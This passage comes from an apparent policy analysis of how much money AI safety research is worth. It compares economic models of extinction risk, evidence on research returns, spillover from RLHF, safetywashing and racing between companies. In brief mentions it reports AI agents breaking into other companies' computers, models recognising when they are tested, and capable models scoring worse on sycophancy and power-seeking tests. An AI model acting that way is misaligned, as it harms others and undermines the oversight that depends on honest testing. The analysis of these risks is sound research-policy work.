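The product is 3.3, so extra work on early arrival seemed about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival, even though his colleagues thought early arrival much less likely. A second model, in which work today attracts more work in future, instead made work on the later case 1.5 times as valuable. The guesses also varied widely, with estimates of how much more work the later case would receive ranging from 1.4 times to 30 times.

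Cotton-Barratt's early period ended in 2035, so it includes both the short and the middle timelines. Someone repeating the exercise now would probably start with much more than 0.22. At even odds, and with the other guesses unchanged, work on the early case would be worth 15 times as much in the first model and three times as much in the second. He also suspected that researchers neglect early scenarios because they fear looking foolish. Years spent preparing for something that doesn't happen will seem wasted, even if the preparation was sensible.

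Money speeds up some work far more than other work. Ten teams can repair ten faults in a model at the same time. But a method can't be tested on the next generation of models until those models exist, and a team can't improve on an experiment until it has the result. Suppose a project contains 40 months of work, of which four months must be done in sequence and the rest can be divided evenly among researchers. One researcher would need 40 months, ten would need 7.6 and a hundred would need 4.4. No budget could bring the project below four months, even if the funder could find enough researchers.

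Testing approaches in parallel wastes money when there is plenty of time. Suppose exactly one of ten approaches works, and each takes a year and $100 million to test. Testing them one at a time takes 5.5 years and costs $550 million on average, because the search stops at the first success. Testing all ten at once takes one year and costs $1 billion. With only three years left, testing one at a time has a 30% chance of finding the approach that works, while testing all ten at once is certain to find it.

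A funder who takes the short timeline seriously should pay for several approaches at once and accept that most of the money will go on failures. The work with the longest chain of steps should start first, because $1 billion spent in the final year of that timeline could pay only for work that can be finished within a year.

Backing several approaches also helps a funder judge how hard the problem is. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. When one fails, the approach may have been bad or the whole problem may be hard, and a funder who has backed only that approach can't tell which. If five unrelated approaches all fail, the more likely explanation is that the problem is hard, which helps the funder decide whether to keep paying for research or press for a slowdown.

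### Safety knowledge that builds up gradually

Gan's model of how an AI company divides its computing power avoids the all-or-nothing assumption. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which lowers the hazard in every later month. Gan measures knowledge by its effect, so a fixed amount always halves the remaining hazard.

The model covers the 18 months that AI takes to go from automating programming to outdoing top experts. Computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the company uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Hazard rises as the AI improves. Half of it depends on how long each level of capability lasts, and half on the size of each advance. If the company changes nothing, the probability of a permanent loss of control is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

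Gan then compares two ways of moving computing power from customers to safety while leaving capability research unchanged. Both deprive customers of 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the company spreads the extra safety work evenly, safety's share of computing power rises from 5% to 14.8% throughout, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and returns to 5% by the midpoint of capability development, the probability falls to 51%.

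Gan repeats the calculation with a starting risk of 25%, which the same approach reduces to 14%. This fall of 11 percentage points and the earlier fall of 24 both come from cutting the total hazard roughly in half. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H here is the hazard added up over the whole period. When the probability falls from 75% to 51%, H falls from 1.39 to 0.71. When it falls from 25% to 14%, H falls from 0.29 to 0.15.

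The model also illustrates marginal and average returns. These are the best results Gan finds when customers supply all the extra computing power.

| Services that customers give up | Remaining risk | Points of risk removed per further 1% of services |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 2.1 |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 0.65 |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 0.17 |

Over the whole 69.1%, risk falls by an average of 0.65 points for each 1% of services. Over the last stretch, it falls by only 0.17 points for each 1%, so a regulator who relied on the average would expect almost four times the actual reduction there.

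These results depend on how productive safety research is. Gan sets this from another judgement in the same worked example, that a cautious approach would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. He interprets that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that safety research is very productive, with about eight months of ordinary safety work halving all later hazard. If the company learned only half as much from the extra computing power, the evenly spread version would leave a risk of about 66% instead of 57.7%.

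Gan also assumes that knowledge keeps its full value as models become more capable, and that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because the final AI is under control and helps to align its successors. The second assumption is especially important, because when Gan lets the danger continue, a fixed division of computing power with the same sacrifice by customers leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe. Lowering the monthly risk saves people only if the danger eventually ends, and otherwise mostly delays the catastrophe.

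A funder can't use the model to estimate what $1 billion buys, because it measures what the company gives up in customer services and includes no prices. It also describes a company that can move chips between uses overnight, which a foundation cannot do. The findings that early action is valuable and that returns shrink as the effort grows still apply to funders. Both follow from the assumption that knowledge lasts, so they would be weaker if it became obsolete quickly.

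### Why MIRI expects almost no return

MIRI thinks an aggressive policy response could still prevent extinction, but it has little hope that more alignment research would do so in time. In explaining why, MIRI disputes particular assumptions in the two models, so an adviser can check how much each objection should reduce the estimate.

One reason is that there would be no second attempt. Engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody to study what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch. Cotton-Barratt's formula assumes that people would recognise a solution when they had one, but with superintelligence they might mistakenly believe they had one and rely on it.

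Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that people can still learn from failures in weaker systems, even if they get only one chance with the first truly dangerous one. Events of the past year support his view, since OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their training or monitoring after their agents broke into other companies' computers. MIRI can answer that a weak system's failures may differ from those of a system that could defeat humanity. This objection is harder to dismiss because models can be aware that they are being tested.

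MIRI also points out that nobody has a theory of trained minds. AI developers therefore can't calculate which goals training will produce, the way a structural engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. They have to rely on trial and error, and they can't easily tell whether they are getting closer to a solution. Any money spent on the wrong kind of work would not count towards Cotton-Barratt's price.

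People have often made things work before they understood the theory, though. They built useful steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics, and vaccinated against smallpox before anyone knew what a virus was. Anthropic found the "spider" pattern inside Claude and changed the answer by replacing it, which suggests that researchers can learn something about a trained mind without a complete theory. But engineers improved early steam boilers after some had exploded and killed people. The comparison works only if people can survive the failures, which raises the objection about second attempts again.

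Finally, MIRI expects methods that work on present systems to fail when AI capability jumps, and it thinks AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. If the jump is large, much of what researchers learned from weaker models may no longer apply. In Gan's terms, the stock of safety knowledge would lose value when the hazard was highest.

Jan Leike's plan responds to this by having each AI help align one that is only slightly more capable. The plan depends on AI improving in small steps, or on developers choosing to take them. The evidence so far covers steps of a few weeks' progress, such as the one from Claude Sonnet 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. A funder could learn more by paying outside teams to apply the same safety method, unchanged, to each new generation of models and publish how quickly it stops working. The results would give both sides measurements on a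 question they now argue from first principles.

Together, MIRI's reasons justify discounting the table's estimates heavily, but not to zero. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that MIRI is right about research should keep a fifth of each figure, so the 0.05 points in the seven-year row would become 0.01. MIRI's argument also applies mainly to alignment methods. Research into how governments could detect a secret training run, for instance, could help even if nobody learns how to align a superintelligence.

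### What research money has bought in other fields

Some of the best evidence on marginal returns comes from medicine. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, examined how NIH grants affected patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Comparing well-funded subjects with poorly funded ones would mislead, because the NIH may give more to subjects that were already promising. To get round this, they used the fact that each NIH institute ranks the applications it receives and funds them in order until the money runs out. Close to that cutoff, luck largely determines whether a line of research wins more or fewer grants than expected.

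They compared the lucky areas with the unlucky ones and found that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The standard error is 1.4, so the true number could plausibly be anything from about zero to 5.4. Half the patents that came from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

The average would have been a poor guide here too. A typical research area received about $41 million and had about 25 related private patents, or 6.1 for every $10 million. That is more than twice the marginal figure, because companies would have produced many of those patents without NIH funding.

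Two of the results are encouraging for anyone considering a larger research budget. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that public grants reduced the total number of private patents in a field. They also found that, among applications close to the cutoff, those with better scores did not lead to noticeably more papers or patents, so the first applications the NIH turned down were probably about as good as the last ones it accepted.

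The first result may not hold for AI safety, because grant-makers and AI companies compete for the same small group of people. A grant used to hire someone away from a company's safety team may add little. The second result is easier to test. A funder could choose at random among applications close to its cutoff, then compare what the funded and rejected applicants had achieved two years later. This comparison would still only measure papers and methods, because nobody can run a trial on a superintelligence to see whether people survive, as medical researchers eventually can with a drug.

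Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied how returns change as a field grows. They define research productivity as the rate of growth divided by the number of researchers. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. They found similar declines in the productivity of research on crop yields and on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

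Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady exponential growth is an odd standard for judging researchers. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling added as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is hardly surprising that it took many more researchers. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

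For safety research, though, the exponential standard may be the right one. Cutting a risk from 20% to 10% and then to 5% halves it twice, and in Gan's model each halving takes the same amount of safety work. If safety research followed the same pattern as chip research, each halving would take more work than the last. With a decline of 6.8% a year, productivity would fall by only about a tenth over Gan's 18 months, but by about three-quarters over twenty years.

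It could also fall much faster than that. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips dropped so sharply because companies expanded research quickly and used up the easier ideas. Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown by about two-thirds a year since 2017, far faster than research effort in any of their examples. But the field is young, and AI agents can now test ideas for a few dollars an hour, so its easier ideas may last longer than the comparison with chips suggests.

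## Calculating how much spending the risk would justify

To compare a cost of $1 billion with a fall of 0.05 percentage points in the risk of extinction, economists convert the fall into money using the value of a statistical life. Governments already use this value to decide which road barriers and pollution rules are worth their cost.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore $10 million.

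Researchers find such figures by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

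The same method works for a danger that everyone shares, because each person still faces their own risk of dying. If the chance of extinction falls by 0.01 percentage points, each American's chance of dying falls by one in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 for a car that reduced their risk by that much has the same selfish reason to pay $1,000 for safer AI. Adding up what everyone would pay gives a value for the whole country, without having to decide how much future generations matter.

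### What $1 billion has to achieve

With 340 million Americans and $10 million a life, the calculation is

value = fall in risk × 340 million × $10 million

In the simplest earlier example, in which other funders spend nothing more, an extra $1 billion (about $3 per American) cut a 10% risk by 0.35 percentage points. That would prevent 1.19 million American deaths on average, a benefit worth about $12 trillion. The spending would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.00003 points, or one chance in 3.4 million.

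The table applies the same calculation to more sceptical estimates. All four rows assume that superintelligence is seven years away and that other funders spend $3 billion a year until then.

| Assumptions | Fall in risk from $1 billion, in points | Value to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk of extinction | 0.05 | $1.7 trillion |
| 3% risk | 0.015 | $510 billion |
| 0.2% risk | 0.001 | $34 billion |
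| 0.2% risk, an 80% chance that research can't work, and half of developers adopting any solution | 0.0001 | $3.4 billion |

Even in the last row, the benefits are more than three times the cost. If the method behind these estimates is roughly right, a grant of this size is worthwhile despite the dispute over p(doom).

But every row assumes that the money helps. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.005 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.001 points, which is worth $34 billion. At even odds the average effect is zero, and if the chance that it helps is 49%, the programme does $3.4 billion of expected harm. A change of one percentage point in the adviser's confidence that the money helps shifts the expected value by $3.4 billion, which is more than the programme's $1 billion cost.

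A grant that passes the break-even test is better than leaving the money with taxpayers, but other grants might do more good. If a health programme could save a life for $1 million, $1 billion would save 1,000 people, and safety research would have to cut the risk by 0.0003 percentage points to match it. That is ten times the break-even figure but still smaller than the reduction in every row except the last. Other ways of preventing extinction are harder to match. If $1 billion spent on detecting engineered diseases cut the risk of extinction by 0.02 points, it would reduce the risk more than the AI research does in every row except the first.

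### Jones's model

The most quoted estimate of the right budget comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones starts from Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid, and he calls the comparison limited. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody knows nearly as much about what safety research will do.

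His second argument uses the value of a life directly. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is between 5% and 6% of GDP a year. This is the most anyone should pay to remove the whole risk, so the right budget also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk.

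Jones builds a model to include that. A typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and spending on safety x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it because it comes later. The best choice satisfies

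u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

In other words, the person should keep spending until the enjoyment lost with the last dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones rearranges this to give s, the share of income to spend on safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last factor, v, is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 180. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so Jones suggests that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be best.

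In the full model, he assumes that half of a 1% risk can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The table gives his main results. The last two columns are a check on them, using GDP of $85,000 per person, the full length of the spending period and the whole value of a life.

| Scenario | Jones's best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains | Total cost per person | Value per person of the fall in risk |
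|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, ten years | 15.8% | 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% | 0.93% | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | $61,000 | $7,000 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
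| The danger comes after twenty years | 10.2% | 0.62% | $173,000 | $38,000 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%.

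### A problem with the cost

In every row of the table, the spending exceeds the value of the risk reduction it achieves. In the baseline, Jones calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk is worth a one-time payment of 60% of one year's GDP. Yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of the removable risk.

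The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model seems to count ten years of spending when it works out how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when it works out the cost. Jones's rule for when to spend nothing shows the effect. With his approximations, zero is best when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (one half), T is the number of years (ten) and WTP is the value of removing that risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The left side is 3, so Jones recommends heavy spending. If all ten years of cost are counted, T drops out and the left side is 0.3, so the best spending is zero. On the baseline assumptions, even the first dollar buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety.

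With the cost counted in full and Jones's other baseline assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in the model is zero until the risk passes about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer to one of the 2023 survey questions, it is about 8% of GDP a year. Very large budgets can therefore still be justified, but Jones's claim that most plausible assumptions support at least 1% of GDP a year no longer holds after the correction.

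The correction applies to the simple formula too. The 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 a person in total. Spread over ten years, that comes to $34 billion a year for 340 million people, more than ten times the worldwide spending identified for 2026. This figure depends entirely on η being 0.01, a value Jones offers only as plausible.

Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and puts it at more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives a lower figure, saying that $100 billion is straightforward to justify. By the break-even calculation, spending $100 billion would have to cut the risk by 0.003 percentage points.

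### How effective the first billion is

The corrected model gives a different result from the break-even table, where $1 billion is easily justified even at a risk of 0.2%, because the two make different assumptions about how effective spending is. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion cuts a 1% risk by about 0.000012 percentage points, less than half the reduction needed to break even. Cotton-Barratt's formula, with superintelligence seven years away, gives a reduction of 0.005 percentage points for the same sum and risk, about 400 times as much. Jones's assumption that half the risk cannot be removed explains only a factor of two.

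Most of the 400-fold gap between the two models comes from the shape of their curves. In Jones's model, the first billion dollars buys hardly more risk reduction than the hundredth, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's, early spending produces most of the reduction. Cotton-Barratt's shape seems more realistic for a young field, where a few million dollars can pay for the first test of a dangerous behaviour. But no experiment supports the level of either curve, and the gap between the models is larger than the hundredfold gap between the low and high estimates of extinction risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on pacing, treats the productivity of safety research as unknown, which better reflects the lack of evidence.

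A funder can learn more by asking what a particular project would change than by choosing between the curves. For example, a grant for outside testers to examine a model before release might lead a company to withhold a dangerous one. The adviser can estimate how often that would happen and how much it would matter. The estimate would still be rough, but others could dispute each part of it.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

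Shulman and Thornley conclude, without modelling the economy, that the spending is justified. They consider catastrophes from nuclear war, engineered disease or AI that would kill at least five billion people. They calculate from published estimates that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and claim that it would cut the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 points. Their calculation has four steps:

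1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, because at least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, which exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction and less conservative assumptions for the other figures, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

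The weak step is the claim that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They support it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know of ours, and say the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they give no evidence from similar programmes.

Their package is also a poor guide to the value of AI research in particular, because at most $10 billion of it would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for detecting and resisting disease. On their most cautious figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points. An adviser should test the two parts separately, because the disease measures could be well worth the money even if the AI research achieved nothing.

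### Paying to remove the risk completely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what share of humanity's consumption a planner acting for everyone would give up, every year forever, to be certain that advanced AI will be safe. If the risk is a 1% chance of immediate extinction plus a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would give up between 12% and 98% of consumption, depending on how fast the economy grows and how much the planner discounts the future.

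These shares are so high partly because of what people would lose. Jones mostly values the remaining years of people alive today, while Growiec and Prettner's planner would lose an endless future in which consumption grows by 5 to 40% a year. Growiec and Prettner's results also depend on the level of consumption at which they assume life has no value. Their tables imply that today's consumption is 47,000 times that level, apparently $47,000 a year compared with $1. If the level were $1,000 a year, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid an immediate 1% risk would fall from 11% to about 5% in the case with the slowest growth and the heaviest discounting.

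Even 5% would be an enormous budget, but it is the amount worth paying for complete safety, which nobody can offer. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research. Their calculation supports this only if the research reduces the risk by enough to justify the extra spending, and they do not estimate that reduction.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises another objection, that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A reader who doubts that it would can use a lower probability of extinction in Jones's formulas, which work with any value.

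### Adding up individual deaths

A 1% chance that all 340 million Americans die has the same expected number of deaths as the certain death of 3.4 million. The value of a statistical life puts both at $34 trillion. Many people would think extinction much worse than this figure implies, because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary reason for thinking so. A family or species can recover from scattered deaths, so people may accept risks to themselves that would be foolish to accept for everyone at once.

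This suggests that the sum is too low. When Jones adds just one future generation the size of the present population, his baseline rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Those percentages have the cost problem described above, but counting future people does raise the spending the risk would justify.

Counting every possible future person would justify almost unlimited spending. Shulman and Thornley think a government that counted them would have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and perhaps build sealed underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would remove that government from office. Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly because a democracy could keep to it.

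The sum can also be too high for large risks. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death can't all pay $100,000 to avoid a one in 100 chance, because many don't have the money. The $12 trillion in the first example comes to $35,000 for every American, including children, so it suggests that a great deal of spending is justified, but it isn't an amount anyone could collect. The method is more reliable at the break-even point, where each person pays $3.

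### Very small probabilities

A probability of one in 3.4 million is far too small for anyone to estimate. Supporters of almost any project with a plausible story could claim it has that chance of preventing extinction, and no government could afford to fund every such project. A critic could just as easily claim that the project has the same chance of causing extinction, and neither side could prove the other wrong.

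Defenders can reply that road safety also depends on small probabilities, since a better barrier hardly changes any one driver's chance of dying. This reply is the weaker of two, because a safety researcher can't count extinctions the way engineers can count the crashes at a thousand barriers. The stronger reply is that the case for funding need not rest on such a small chance. The fall of 0.015 points in the table is about one in 6,700, and an adviser can at least argue about whether that is too high. A sensible rule would be to fund a project only if there is a reasoned case for an effect at least a hundred times the break-even figure. For a $1 billion project, the effect would have to be at least 0.003 points.

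### Discounting, and who should pay

On the short timeline, discounting hardly matters. At 7% a year, the highest rate Shulman and Thornley use, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as a life saved now, and a life saved in thirty years for about an eighth. Even that raises the break-even figure for $1 billion only to about 0.0002 points. Discounting matters much more in Growiec and Prettner's calculations, because most of the value there lies in the distant future.

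These sums count only American lives, although research that prevented extinction would save everyone. A government might therefore hope that another country will pay. But a cheap and effective programme is worth funding for the United States even if no other country contributes. The decision is harder for smaller countries. A country of ten million people that put the same value on a life would need the risk to fall by 0.001 percentage points to justify spending $1 billion alone, which is about the reduction the table gives for a 0.2% risk.

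Sharing the cost makes larger programmes worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not fund it alone, but a group of countries could. According to Gilson, Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. The companies creating the risk would then bear some of the cost, which they have little reason to do voluntarily while their rivals keep racing.

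## Checking that the funding does not raise the risk

Safety research looks like good value because the stakes are so high, but the same stakes make it dangerous to get wrong. Safety funding could raise the risk by paying for discoveries that make AI more capable, by encouraging companies to take more risks, or by buying reassurance from researchers who depend on the companies they are checking.

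### Capability spillover and the case of RLHF

The standard example of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the model towards answers it scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards alignment. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the technique, and companies across the industry rushed to compete. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives RLHF as its example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

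Christiano defended the work on RLHF in 2023, arguing that more ambitious alignment methods build on it, so somebody had to get the simple version working to find out where it fails. He thought others would soon have developed it anyway, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that if RLHF had been held back, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they recognized what the models could do. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including some on early language models, had brought powerful AI a few days nearer.

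In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic replied that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2 to 5% of a year's total investment in AI, broadly defined, and guessed that an increase of that size would bring powerful AI one or two weeks nearer. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it one to four weeks nearer, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. On the critic's estimates, RLHF alone brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks nearer.

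Neither of them had much evidence. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse in public than ChatGPT and had apparently not been trained with RLHF, though that was an outsider's guess.

Christiano's exchange rate between money and time still suggests that spending on safety research is too small to bring superintelligence much nearer by itself. If an entire $1 billion programme acted like ordinary AI investment, it would add about 0.14% to the $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026. At his rate, that would bring superintelligence about ten hours nearer. RLHF mattered because it was a good idea that companies badly wanted. A funder should therefore worry less about the average project than about the few that would be very valuable to a company if they succeeded.

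Safety funding can also speed up AI through the people it supports. Christiano thought the strongest case against his old team was that safety-minded researchers had helped train language models at all, and that RLHF itself mattered less. A training programme whose graduates mostly go on to build more capable models may speed up AI even if its own research does not.

Some safety research has the opposite side effect. For example, the repairs by Anthropic's agents seemed to make a small model worse at following instructions.

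### What the safetywashing study measured

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined a related problem, that a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general ability into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. Then they ranked the models by that score and by each safety test, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, zero means there is no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe.

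| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
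| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety tests correlate with capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Developers cite such results. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on one part of a bias test as a measure of safety, although that part mainly checks comprehension and has a 76.8% correlation with capability.

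The last two rows, on flattery and power-seeking, matter more to a funder. More capable models did worse on both, so nobody could count on bigger models to fix those faults. Both faults are also more relevant to the argument for extinction than common misconceptions are.

The study shows that truthfulness scores would probably have risen anyway as models grew, not that research on truthfulness makes models more capable. A grant for that research is therefore wasteful, but it is harmful only if somebody relies on the higher score. A test that correlates highly with accuracy can still be useful. For example, the Brier score, one measure of whether models know how sure to be, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across models. Researchers can still use it to tell which of two training methods works better on the same model, because the model's general ability is much the same in both cases.

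A July 2026 audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied similar checks to safety tests for AI agents. One test measures whether an agent goes along with harmful requests, and another includes a measure of how well a model recognises that an agent's behaviour was harmless. Among seven models, those that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The correlation was −0.64, but with so few models, chance alone gives a correlation that strong about one time in seven. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02 and the apparent trade-off vanished. The audit did not find a single underlying quality that could be called safety, so a good score on one of these tests is little reason to expect a good score on another.

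Both studies measured tests, not how much a particular piece of safety research adds to capability, which is what a funder most needs to know. Gan estimates how much that knowledge would help a regulator who must fix a company's safety share in advance. When customers give up 11.5% of their services, not knowing how safety research works adds at most 5.9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Finding out whether safety work advances capability would remove all of that added risk, while finding out whether it is unproductive would remove none of it.

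### Safer systems and bolder companies

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it usually cancels only part of the benefit. In 2022, Robert Trager and four co-authors modeled what happens when the people taking the risks are also racing one another. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the results.

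In the model, companies can get more performance by accepting more risk. A breakthrough in safety research makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets a company increase performance at the same risk, and a company that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. As an invented example, suppose each step up in performance doubles the risk, and companies have settled at a 4% risk. A breakthrough then halves the risk at every level. The risk falls to 2% if companies keep performance the same, returns to 4% if they take one more step, and reaches 8% if they take two. Total risk rises only if the extra performance multiplies the risk by more than the research divided it.

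In Trager's model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety improvement. According to Modeling Cooperation, the improvement can raise the overall risk only if it works at every level of performance and one particular formula decides who wins the race. They call both assumptions restrictive and think this result is highly unlikely in practice.

Companies also can't offset safety improvements by increasing performance if doing so has become too expensive. A company that cares little about safety may already be at that limit, in which case any safety improvement it adopts reduces the risk. A fairly careful company has more room to speed up, so small improvements may achieve nothing, and only large ones can be relied on to help. Careful companies are also the most likely to use the research, so a funder can't assume that small improvements will reduce the risk.

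*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives another reason not to expect research to slow a race. In its model, two firms continually choose a speed between zero and one, while safety advances at a fixed rate below one. The danger grows with the gap between the leading firm's capability and safety. Both firms may race at full speed even if safety advances almost as fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a further result of this model, that permanent racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high. Research that lowers the danger could therefore help to keep a race going, although the race itself would be less dangerous. Over ten months at full speed, the gap grows by 5 if safety advances at half the maximum speed, and by only 1 if it advances at nine-tenths.

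Evidence about real behaviour is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. Raising the risk they personally faced seemed to make them a little more careful, but the effect was not statistically significant. If companies behave the same way, their rivals' conduct may influence them more than a modest change in the risk.

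OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 shows how compensation can work, because tighter controls allowed the training to resume. The risk was presumably lower than if OpenAI had resumed without the controls, but higher than if it had not resumed.

### When money for one company makes a race worse

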